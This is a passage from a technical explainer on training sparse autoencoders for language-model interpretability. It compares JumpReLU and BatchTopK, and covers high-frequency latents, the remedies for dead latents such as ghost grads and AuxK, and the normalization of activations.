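In experiments, the difference is smaller than one would expect from this argument. In the comparison described earlier, Bussmann and colleagues even found lower reconstruction error with BatchTopK than with the original kind of JumpReLU SAE.

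Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. The data combined 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents. The two kinds of SAE were almost equally good at detecting the true features when L0 was 20 or 25, and their reconstructions were very similar.

*Sparse but Wrong* found a clearer difference when it compared BatchTopK with Anthropic's version of JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, after 1 billion training tokens. The test was sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can recognize a property of a text from a few latents, here 16. The two methods performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The paper's tentative explanation is that BatchTopK's single threshold becomes too low for some latents while it is still too high for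 others. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, where this advantage would matter less.

A target-L0 loss or an automatic controller removes most of the trial and error in reaching a chosen L0 with JumpReLU, but researchers still have to choose ε, the initial thresholds and the penalty schedule. BatchTopK is therefore simpler for training a few SAEs at an ordinary L0. JumpReLU makes more sense when L0 is high or when latents seem to need very different thresholds.

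Researchers continued to use both methods in 2026. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used JumpReLU for SAEs on Qwen3 models, citing JumpReLU's slight advantage over Gated and TopK SAEs and its track record in Google DeepMind's earlier Gemma Scope collection.

Anthropic's June 2026 update presents SAEs that reconstruct the average activation over a conversation turn instead of each token's activation. The accompanying paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, with 32,768 latents and k = 128 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Setting k directly made it simple to give every design the same budget of active latents, including one that splits it between two SAEs with 64 each. The work came from Anthropic's Fellows program and used an open model, so it doesn't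 show that Anthropic stopped using JumpReLU on Claude. Anthropic's May 2026 update studies latents from cross-layer transcoders and does not name their activation function.

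## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

In an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on fewer than one token in a thousand. But a few latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and some on as many as half. These high-frequency latents, which many papers call dense latents, became more common when researchers moved away from the L1 penalty. They may be artefacts of the training loss or represent signals that the subject model carries on most tokens.

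### Why they make an SAE harder to interpret

If a latent fires on a third of all tokens, seeing it fire reveals much less about the token than seeing a more specific latent fire, such as the Arabic-script latent from the one-layer model. The frequent latent also turns up in the analysis of almost every passage, so failing to explain it does more harm than failing to explain a rare one.

Average interpretability scores hide this problem. In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme case in which an SAE uses a small share of its latents to copy every dimension of its input and the rest to detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. On the 3,584-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the copying latents would make up less than 3% of a dictionary of 131,072. The average score would be high even though the copying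 latents did all the reconstruction and explained nothing.

The team therefore recommends also weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. Suppose 99 latents each score 0.8 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, while one latent scores 0.1 and fires on 30%. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.27.

### How the penalty affects firing frequency

An L1 penalty grows with the strength of an activation, while an L0 penalty is the same for strong and weak activations. Suppose one latent reproduces a signal of strength 5 and another a signal of strength 1, each present on 40% of tokens. The strong latent removes an average squared error of 0.4 × 25 = 10, and the weak one removes 0.4. Ignoring shrinkage, their average L1 penalties are 2λ and 0.4λ, so the strong latent removes 5 times as much error per unit of penalty. With an L0 penalty, the average is 0.4λ for both, so the strong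 latent removes 25 times as much. TopK also favors strong latents, because it keeps the largest pre-activations.

How often a latent fires doesn't affect this comparison, because the error it removes and the penalty it incurs are both proportional to its frequency. By this argument, high-frequency latents should appear only where the activations contain a strong signal on many tokens, for example in a few dimensions with unusually large values.

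The tanh penalty that Anthropic tried in February 2024 to avoid shrinkage also barely increases once an activation is strong. The most frequent latents in these SAEs fired on over 10% of tokens, considerably more than under L1. The team suspected that L1 works partly because it penalizes strong activations. Raising the tanh penalty did not remove the high-frequency latents, though it should have if, as in the simplest version of this theory, they survive because the total penalty on them is too low. One possible reason is that a larger coefficient raises the penalty on every latent, and those with strong activations are the last to disappear. Anthropic said it had no solid theoretical understanding of the link between the penalty and high-frequency latents.

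### How common they are

In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Cunningham and Conerly found more high-frequency latents in TopK SAEs than in Gated SAEs, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable when many latents were active per token.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then counted such latents in their SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens were more common in the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in the Gated SAEs, which keep an L1 penalty. But they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary even in the SAEs with the highest L0.

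High-frequency latents are a small share of the dictionary but a larger share of the latents active on an average token. An SAE at the 0.06% limit would have about 79 of them. If each fired on 10% of tokens, about 8 would be active on an average token, and if each fired on 30%, about 24 would be. All of these SAEs had an L0 below 100.

In the sparsest SAEs, the share of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens fell close to zero. Some of these latents may still exist but fire less often, since a higher activation threshold can lower a latent's frequency from, say, 15% to 8%. The comparison between architectures also depends on the cutoff. Gated SAEs had about as many latents above 1% as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. They may therefore divide the same signals among more latents, each of which fires less often.

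### Penalizing frequency directly

If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, the average L0 is the sum of all the $p_i$. An L0 penalty therefore depends only on the total. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs as much as 400 latents that each fire on 0.1%. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to constant factors, their penalty is

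$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. In training, the team estimates each $p_i$ from the current batch, and the penalty again adjusts only the thresholds.

With $p_0$ = 0.1, the penalty on a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens is 1% larger than under an L0 penalty, while the penalty on one that fires on 30% is four times as large. For the latent at 30%, each additional activation adds λ(1 + 2 × 0.3/0.1) = 7λ to the penalty. In the one-latent example from the previous section, where λ = 2, this would raise the best threshold from √2 ≈ 1.41 to √14 ≈ 3.74. But the latent fires less often as its threshold rises, which reduces the extra penalty, so the best threshold lies between these values.

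Penalizing only the squared frequencies would avoid having to choose $p_0$, but it would penalize rare latents too weakly. For a given average frequency, the penalty is also lowest when all latents fire equally often. According to Smith and colleagues, the resulting dictionary has neither very frequent nor very rare latents.

The team tested the combined penalty with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty suppressed high-frequency latents and had little effect on the rest of the distribution. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss, but still compared favorably with TopK and Gated SAEs. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that removing these latents might bring JumpReLU's reconstruction back close to that of Gated SAEs. The 2025 result suggests that reconstruction worsens less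 than they had warned it might.

The penalty's effect on interpretability was less clear. Frequency-weighted scores tended to be better than with the ordinary JumpReLU loss, though Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Unweighted scores showed no clear pattern. Above a certain L0, the penalized SAEs became more interpretable as more latents were active, and the team could not explain why.

An SAE can also lower this penalty by splitting a latent into several that each fire on fewer tokens. With $p_0$ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 2λ. Four latents that each cover a quarter of those tokens have a combined penalty of 0.8λ, even if none of them is easier to understand. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and add that it may also happen in Gated SAEs.

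A commenter on the update's section about the penalty, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected that high-frequency latents might be directions in a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. The team found this plausible and said it had shared the method as a proof of concept. Google DeepMind later used a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents in the public collection of SAEs described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

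### Evidence that the model carries dense signals

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether high-frequency latents reflect structure in the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the high-frequency latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned almost no high-frequency latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, many high-frequency latents still formed.

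So these latents depend on the data, not only on the loss. But the experiment doesn't show that each one corresponds to a dense feature. Training might merge several sparse features into one latent, and removing the subspace would remove those features too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some high-frequency latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. They also found that the number of high-frequency latents levels off early and stays stable, but an artefact of the loss could be just as stable.

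Many high-frequency latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both positive and negative values. The team compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, and took the highest product as the latent's score. For example, two similarities of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

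The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn a consistent high-frequency subspace but different latents within it. One possible explanation is that the direction of a latent has little effect on sparsity when the latent is active on most tokens, so many sets of directions work about equally well. A single latent may then have no clear meaning even if the subspace does.

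The most direct evidence comes from changing the model's activations. In layer 25, about 40% of the high-frequency latents read noticeably from the ten directions that matter least to the matrix that produces the next-token scores, compared with 0.4% of all latents. The model rescales the residual stream before applying this matrix, so a large component along one of these directions shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. Removing the direction of one such pair made predictions more certain, and holding the rescaling fixed made this effect much smaller. The model therefore seems to use this direction to control how certain its predictions are. Some of the other latents in this group had almost no effect.

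Another group of latents seems to track whichever topic is active in a passage. In one passage, a pair of latents in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering the model toward one latent of a pair often moved its text toward the matching topic. For the eleven pairs that steered best, a language model compared the steered text with examples from the same passage and called 2% to 5% of cases unclear. When the examples came from other passages, it called 53% to 80% unclear. Standard automated explanation looks for one meaning across many passages, so it would probably give such a latent a low score even though the model uses it.

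Sun and colleagues also identified several simpler types:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- Some latents in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- In layer 25, 21 latents that raise or lower the scores of next tokens beginning with a particular letter make up about 20% of the high-frequency latents.
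- One pair represents most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Changing L0 or dictionary width neither removed such latents nor added many more.

These types cover fewer than half of the high-frequency latents, and the team studied them mainly in one model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents.

In April 2025, Anthropic examined a much wider dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. It found plausible interpretations for six of the ten most frequent latents, including ones for newlines, commas and content words. Because such a wide dictionary might be expected to split frequent latents into more specific ones, the team took their survival as a sign that they all have some interpretable role. Anthropic found no opposite pairs, but transcoders and SAEs solve different problems, so their latents need not have the same geometry.

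### What would distinguish artefacts from dense signals

Low interpretability scores don't show whether a latent is a meaningless mixture or a signal whose meaning depends on the passage, because either may be hard to describe. Interventions are more informative. If a high-frequency latent represents a signal that the model uses, removing its direction should change the output in a specific, predictable way that removing other directions with the same variance does not. The control directions need the same variance because removing any strong component can disturb the model.

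Synthetic data would test whether the loss itself produces latents that fire often. If every feature in the data is rare but the SAE still learns latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, those latents are artefacts. Researchers could then add one feature that is present on most tokens and check whether the SAE represents it with one latent or a pair of opposite latents, or mixes it with the rare features.

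On real models, researchers could examine which latents replace a high-frequency latent after training with a frequency penalty. If the new latents respond to separate concepts and affect the output separately, the original was probably a mixture. If they split the original's tokens between them but their decoder vectors still point in nearly the same direction, the penalty has probably split a dense signal. Researchers could apply the same check to Gated SAEs by testing whether the latents that fire on 1% to 10% of tokens span the subspace that TopK represents with fewer, more frequent latents.

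## Dead latents: why they arise and how they are prevented

Some latents stop firing. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents use memory and compute but contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so an SAE with many of them is effectively much narrower than its stated width.

### How a latent dies

Early in training, a latent's decoder vector may have little to do with the inputs that activate it. Suppose the input, after subtracting the decoder bias, is (3, 4), and the only active latent has the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and the decoder vector (0.8, −0.6). Its activation is 5, so it contributes (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the input. The squared error is 50 with the latent on and 25 with it off. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes the activation down, and an L1 penalty pushes it down further.

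If a latent's pre-activation falls below zero on every token before its decoder vector points in a useful direction, the ReLU always outputs zero. The latent's own weights then get no gradient, so they can't recover.

In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive pre-activations can also die if it never ranks among the top k. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such latents can return without receiving a gradient, because the activations of live latents shrink during training and the dead ones move up the ranking. A latent whose pre-activations are all negative depends on changes in the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from every input, to return. On synthetic data with a large constant offset, the low-ranking latents returned within about 200,000 steps, but some of those with negative pre-activations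 were still dead after 2 million.

### The ultralow-density cluster

A latent that fires on only a few tokens in a million may be as useless as a dead one. In very wide SAEs, the 2023 team found most latents in an "ultralow density cluster" of this kind. Neel Nanda examined the cluster in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), using an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on another one-layer model. No latents were completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These contributed only about one percentage point of the 92% loss recovered.

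The encoder vectors of these latents were almost identical, but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. For 97.5% of the latents, the encoder vector's cosine similarity with the cluster's average was above 0.95, and one input activated 95% of the cluster. An SAE trained with another random seed learned the same encoder direction, which suggested that the direction came from the subject model, but Nanda could not find a meaning for it. Forcing the encoder to avoid that direction produced a new cluster with a different shared direction.

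In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that latents can die because some of the subject model's neurons are only weakly active on all text. The encoder subtracts the decoder bias from its input, so each of these neurons contributes nearly the same nonzero value on every token, and a latent's weight on that neuron acts like an extra bias. If the value is always about 0.1, a weight of −2 adds −0.2 to the latent's pre-activation on every token.

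A latent that never develops a useful decoder direction keeps getting gradients that lower its activation. These gradients reduce its encoder bias and change its encoder weights on weakly active neurons in whatever direction lowers the pre-activation. Its weights on all other neurons shrink toward zero. Failed latents therefore end up with the same few weights, even across random seeds, because those weights depend on the subject model's neurons. On this account, the shared direction is a side effect of the L1 penalty killing latents before they become useful, and it has no hidden meaning.

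A commenter on Nanda's post had suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so a latent that fires on one token in a million gets a hundredth as many updates as one that fires on one in 10,000. Latents therefore die more slowly as they fire less often, and many may be nearly dead when training stops.

### How the share of dead latents grew

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that the share of dead latents grew with dictionary width and could easily exceed 50% in very large SAEs, even with resampling. By April, a new recipe had brought it below 1%, and Anthropic reported widening dictionaries to several million latents "without issues". The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, published a month later, had far more dead latents:

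| Subject model | Dictionary width | Main remedies | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, Anthropic | 131,072 in the published runs | Transpose initialization, gradual rise of λ | Under 1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | Same | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | Same | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | Same | 65% |
| GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Transpose initialization, AuxK loss | 7% |

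On Claude 3 Sonnet, going from 4 million to 34 million latents added about 29 million latents but only 9 million live ones.

The three Sonnet SAEs share a subject model, a training site and an L1 coefficient, so they are the best evidence in the table that width matters. But training length may have differed too. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for the widest SAE to minimize loss for a fixed compute budget, and did not publish the step count for any of the three.

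The effect of longer training depends on the recipe. With the 2023 recipe, longer training caused more of the ultralow-density latents to die. Gao and colleagues found that with AuxK or transpose initialization, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell. They also noticed, but did not systematically test, that lower learning rates led to fewer dead latents.

The definition of a dead latent may inflate the number of dead latents reported for wide dictionaries, whose latents tend to fire less often. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million on average has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

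The difference between 65% dead latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and 7% on GPT-4 is weak evidence for the effect of OpenAI's remedies, because these SAEs also differ in subject model, width, activation function and training length. The experiments on GPT-2 small are more informative because they kept the subject model, width and k the same. In those experiments, combining AuxK with transpose initialization produced most of the reduction from 90%.

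Dead latents can also be common when the dictionary is narrow and the subject model isn't very large. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs with only 16,384 latents on Qwen3-8B, without an auxiliary loss and for only 50 million tokens. Between 61% and 83% of the latents were dead, depending on the layer. In short runs on Gemma 2 2B, the range was 54% to 69%.

### Resampling

Resampling, the remedy in the 2023 recipe, resets dead latents to point toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. A resampled latent can then reduce some of that error, so it is less likely to die again. Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents four times per run in their ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, and all three kinds had few dead latents.

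The new direction given to a reset latent may matter. Nanda reset latents to random weights, and 60% of them ended up in the ultralow-density cluster. *Towards Monosemanticity* used the full procedure for its SAE with 4,096 latents, of which about 4% were dead and 7% were in the cluster. Nanda suggested that the simpler resets might explain the difference, but Nanda's dictionary was also four times as wide and was trained on a different language model.

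Resampling adds little compute, but researchers have to choose a schedule, and latents that die after the last reset stay dead. Some researchers still use it with TopK. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on Pythia-70M and resets dead latents toward the worst-reconstructed input in the current batch, but stops resetting them when more than 80% of latents are dead.

### Ghost grads

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic introduced ghost grads, an extra loss that gives dead latents a gradient at every step:

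1. Find the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Run the SAE a second time with only these latents, using an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error left by the normal SAE.
4. Compute the squared difference between that error and the scaled output.
5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

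Training treats both scaling factors as constants when computing gradients. The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a very negative pre-activation gets a gradient.

Suppose the reconstruction error has length 2, and the only dead latent has a pre-activation of −3 and a decoder vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the error. The exponential of −3 is about 0.05, which step 3 scales up to 1. Since the output is shorter than the error, increasing it would lower the loss. Before the last rescaling, the gradient for the pre-activation is −2 × (2 − 1) × 1 = −2, so the update raises the pre-activation. If the decoder vector were perpendicular to the error, the gradient would be +2 and the pre-activation would fall. Ghost grads therefore tend to raise the pre-activations of dead latents that could reduce the error, and they also turn the decoder vectors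 toward it.

Anthropic found that SAEs trained this way had very few dead latents, often none. They performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic thought this was often worth it when the alternative was a larger SAE with more than half its latents dead.

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug that had applied ghost grads to every latent at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also said ghost grads helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones. In March, it wrote that several earlier techniques no longer brought meaningful improvements after other changes and bug fixes. It added notes to its posts on ghost grads pointing readers to this update. The April recipe used neither ghost grads nor resampling.

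Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) suggests why the bug helped. The original loss gives each dead latent a gradient inversely proportional to the number of dead latents. A single dead latent in a wide SAE therefore gets a far larger update than it would if many others were dead too. Applying the loss to every latent at the start makes each latent's gradient smaller.

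Google DeepMind's team corrected this by multiplying the loss by the share of latents that were dead. The original method kept latents alive but gave a worse trade-off between L0 and loss recovered than resampling. The corrected version roughly matched resampling, and applying it to all latents at the start no longer helped. These results held from one-layer models up to Pythia-2.8B.

The team also had to cap the exponential at 1, because latents wrongly marked as dead sometimes fired strongly and made training diverge. Each update took 50% longer with ghost grads, though total training time rose by at most about 25%. The team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

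### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI separately adopted a simpler way to prevent dead latents. They initialize the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out pointing in the same direction. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training.

In the example at the start of this section, the latent's encoder vector was (0.6, 0.8) but its decoder vector was (0.8, −0.6). If the decoder vector is also (0.6, 0.8), the latent's activation of 5 contributes (3, 4), which reproduces the input exactly. More generally, a single active latent with matching encoder and decoder vectors of length 1 and no encoder bias reduces the squared error by the square of its activation. The first gradient updates are therefore less likely to deactivate it.

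Transpose initialization adds no compute to training. On GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents, Gao and colleagues found that it also substantially reduced reconstruction error. In their experiments, scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same norm as the inputs made no difference when the encoder and decoder directions already matched.

Transpose initialization does not prevent all dead latents. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used it, and so did Google DeepMind's Gated SAEs, which still needed resampling until the team adopted the norm-weighted version of their loss.

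### The AuxK loss

Gao and colleagues combined transpose initialization with AuxK, a simpler relative of ghost grads. On each token, AuxK takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones:

$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}}=W_d\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{dead}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

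Here $\mathbf{z}_{\text{dead}}$ contains the activations of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ highest-ranking dead latents and zeros elsewhere. The team usually marked a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and set α to 1/32. They set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the residual stream width, which gave 512 for GPT-2 small. The results were not very sensitive to α or $k_{\text{aux}}$.

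For example, suppose the error is (0, 2) and one dead latent has an activation of 1 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The remaining error is (−0.6, 1.2). Before multiplying by α, the gradient of the auxiliary loss with respect to the activation is −2 × (−0.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8) = −1.2, so the update raises the activation. The decoder vector moves in the direction (−0.6, 1.2), toward the error. If the latent later ranks among the top k on some token, the main loss starts to train it too.

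AuxK reuses the pre-activations from the main encoder pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute. Gao and colleagues normalized the auxiliary loss separately for each token because the size of the error changes during training. At large scale, the loss very occasionally produced invalid numbers, which they replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing.

Unlike ghost grads, AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token still gets no gradient. In synthetic experiments by Simon and colleagues, AuxK mainly kept the pre-activations of live latents from falling below zero and did little for latents whose pre-activations started there.

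This limitation seems to matter little for most language models. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, almost no latents were dead on Qwen3-8B with AuxK, even with 65,536 latents, four times as many as in the runs without AuxK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls transpose initialization and AuxK the two standard remedies for TopK SAEs, and still uses 512 latents and a coefficient of 1/32 for AuxK.

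### Anthropic's pre-act loss and bias initialization

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe of January 2025 has a different loss for inactive latents, which it calls the pre-act loss. For thresholds $\theta_i$ and decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$, Anthropic gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_P=\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-f_i)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2 ,$$

with $\lambda_P$ = 0.000003. In this formula, $f_i$ is the activation after the threshold, which is zero for a silent latent. Taken literally, the loss then gives a silent latent's encoder no gradient and can only lower its threshold or shorten its decoder vector. The threshold always stays positive, so lowering it could never revive a latent whose pre-activations are all negative.

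The name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, and this reading also fits the loss's purpose better. With a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of −3, the loss before multiplying by $\lambda_P$ and the decoder length would be 4, and its gradient would raise the pre-activation directly. The Kempner Institute's *Dead codes* documents a similar remedy that explicitly uses pre-activations. For latents that stay inactive throughout a batch, it subtracts their average pre-activation from the loss.

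The coefficient $\lambda_P$ has to be tiny because even a live latent is inactive on most tokens. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, its main sparsity penalty at λ = 20 averages at most 0.0002 per token, only 67 times $\lambda_P$.

The recipe also sets each encoder bias so that the latent initially fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the dictionary width. In a dictionary of 1 million latents, that is 1% of tokens. At any width above 10,000, about 10,000 latents are initially active per token, far more than in a finished SAE. The sparsity penalty rises gradually, so latents can learn useful directions before it becomes strong.

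With so many latents active, the first reconstructions could be far too large, so the recipe multiplies the copied encoder vectors by n/m, where n is the number of entries in the input. With Anthropic's random decoder weights, the initial output would then be about a third of the input if every latent fired, regardless of width. This scaling addresses a problem Anthropic had noted in April 2024, that the initial reconstruction loss grew with width.

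Anthropic found the pre-act loss "extremely helpful" and considers the bias initialization important. It published no dead-latent counts or ablations for either, so their separate effects are unknown.

### How width and sparsity affect revival

In a TopK SAE with m latents, k of which are active per token, each latent activates on an average of k/m of tokens. With k = 32 and 2 million latents, each latent activates about 150 times per 10 million tokens on average. Lowering k or raising m reduces the number of activations available to train each latent, and the weaker latents stop activating first.

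*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) measured the effect of k on SAEs with 9,216 latents for Gemini text embeddings. Without an auxiliary loss, 29% of the latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. An AuxK-style loss cut the share to 0.4% at k = 64 and 2% at k = 128, though results varied widely between the three random seeds.

Even with AuxK, sparser SAEs may need much more training to revive their dead latents. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. Revival took much longer at lower k, especially in wider dictionaries. Some of the sparsest SAEs never reached 90% live latents, although the full dataset had 2.39 billion activation vectors. MacMillan and Ouellette kept the AuxK settings fixed and suggested that tuning them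 might help.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a similar effect on synthetic data with known features. At an L0 of 15, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK SAEs despite an auxiliary loss. The increase was larger in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing width. Most of these latents still fired, but less than once per dead-latent window. They take this as a sign that training had settled into poor local minima. An auxiliary loss adapted to the nested dictionaries reduced dead latents and improved the SAEs.

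### Why a live latent may still be meaningless

A latent counts as live if it fires even once in the chosen window. By this standard, all the latents in Nanda's ultralow-density cluster were live, yet they had no clear meaning and contributed almost nothing to reconstruction.

Revival methods can add more latents of this kind. AuxK trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error, which may include noise as well as features that the SAE has missed. The pre-act loss raises pre-activations regardless of the error, so it can make a latent fire before the latent is useful.

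Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on ESM3, a protein model, where they could compare latents with known biological concepts. About 75% of the latents in their baseline SAE died. Normalizing each input with LayerNorm reduced this to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts.

SAEs with similarly few dead latents can differ in quality. *Size Doesn't Matter* compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that score latents by their cosine similarity to the input. With the auxiliary loss, both kinds had at least 99% live latents and explained nearly the same share of variance, but the cosine-scored SAEs did 14.6% better at sparse probing.

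## Input normalization and outlier activations

Activation vectors have much larger norms in some models, layers and tokens than in others. A sparsity coefficient or threshold suits only activations of a certain norm, so most training recipes rescale the activations first. Rescaling alone doesn't solve the related problem of outliers, where a few dimensions or tokens can have values far larger than the rest.

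### Why settings fail at a different scale

Suppose a team tunes an L1 coefficient on one layer and reuses it on another whose activations are the same but scaled up by a factor of 10. If the SAE's biases and latent activations also grow by a factor of 10, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 but the L1 penalty grows only by a factor of 10, so the penalty has a tenth of its former weight relative to the error.

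In the one-latent example with λ = 2, the latent fires when its true strength exceeds 1. The threshold is still 1 on the second layer, but that corresponds to a strength of 0.1 on the first. Many signals that were too weak to activate latents on the first layer therefore activate them on the second, making the SAE much less sparse. Restoring the original sparsity requires λ = 20.

An L0 penalty depends even more on scale, because the number of active latents doesn't grow with the activations at all. If the activations become c times as long, a JumpReLU SAE needs three changes:

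$$\theta\to c\,\theta,\qquad \varepsilon\to c\,\varepsilon,\qquad \lambda\to c^2\lambda .$$

When the inputs are scaled by c, the pre-activations grow by the same factor, so the threshold θ must also grow by c to keep the same latents active. The window around the threshold, of width ε, must widen by c to contain the same tokens. The squared error grows by c², so λ must also grow by c². Each token's term in the threshold gradient, 2θ **d**·(**x** − **x̂**) − λ, then grows by c². Dividing by the wider window leaves a gradient c times as large, which is correct because the loss grew by c² and the threshold by c.

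If ε stays the same while the activations' norms become 10 times as large, the window contains only about a tenth as many tokens, which makes the threshold gradient noisier.

Simon and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on unnormalized activations with a target L0 of 64 and a penalty weight of 1. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, L0 ended above 640 even after they subtracted the mean activation. They concluded that JumpReLU's soft threshold could not keep such inputs sparse, but the scale of the activations may help to explain the result. At an L0 of 640, the target penalty is only (640/64 − 1)² = 81, while their measurements imply that the centred activations have squared lengths of over 25 million.

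### Ways to rescale the input

Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant that makes the average vector length √n, where n is the number of entries. This is intended to give the same λ the same effect in subject models of different sizes. At this scale, the projection of an activation onto a random direction has a mean square of about 1 for any n, so λ acts against interference of a similar size in each model. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe also uses one constant, but sets the mean squared length to 1.

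A few extremely long vectors affect these two constants differently. Suppose 99 tokens have length 10 and one has length 1,000. The average length, which Anthropic's method uses, is 19.9, while the root mean square length, which Google DeepMind's uses, is about 100. The ordinary tokens therefore end up at about half the intended length with Anthropic's method and about a tenth with Google DeepMind's.

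Gao and colleagues normalize each token's activation vector separately. They subtract the mean of its entries from each entry, then divide the resulting vector by its Euclidean length. For example, (1, 2, 6) becomes (−2, −1, 3) and then about (−0.53, −0.27, 0.80), and (10, 20, 60) gives the same result. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove a dimension that is large on every token. If one of 768 entries is always 1,000 and the others are near zero, the mean is only about 1.3, so the large entry stays near 999.

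Whitening subtracts the dataset's mean vector, rotates the activations onto their principal components, and scales each component to the same variance. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one component and 1 along another. If an SAE reconstructs the first component with a typical error of 10 and ignores the second, its squared errors are 100 and 1. After whitening, these become 0.01 and 1, so training concentrates on the second component.

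| Method | What the SAE's input loses |
|---|---|
| One constant for the dataset | Only the original unit of length |
| Centring and unit length for each token | The token's length and the average of its entries |
| Whitening | The differences in variance between directions |

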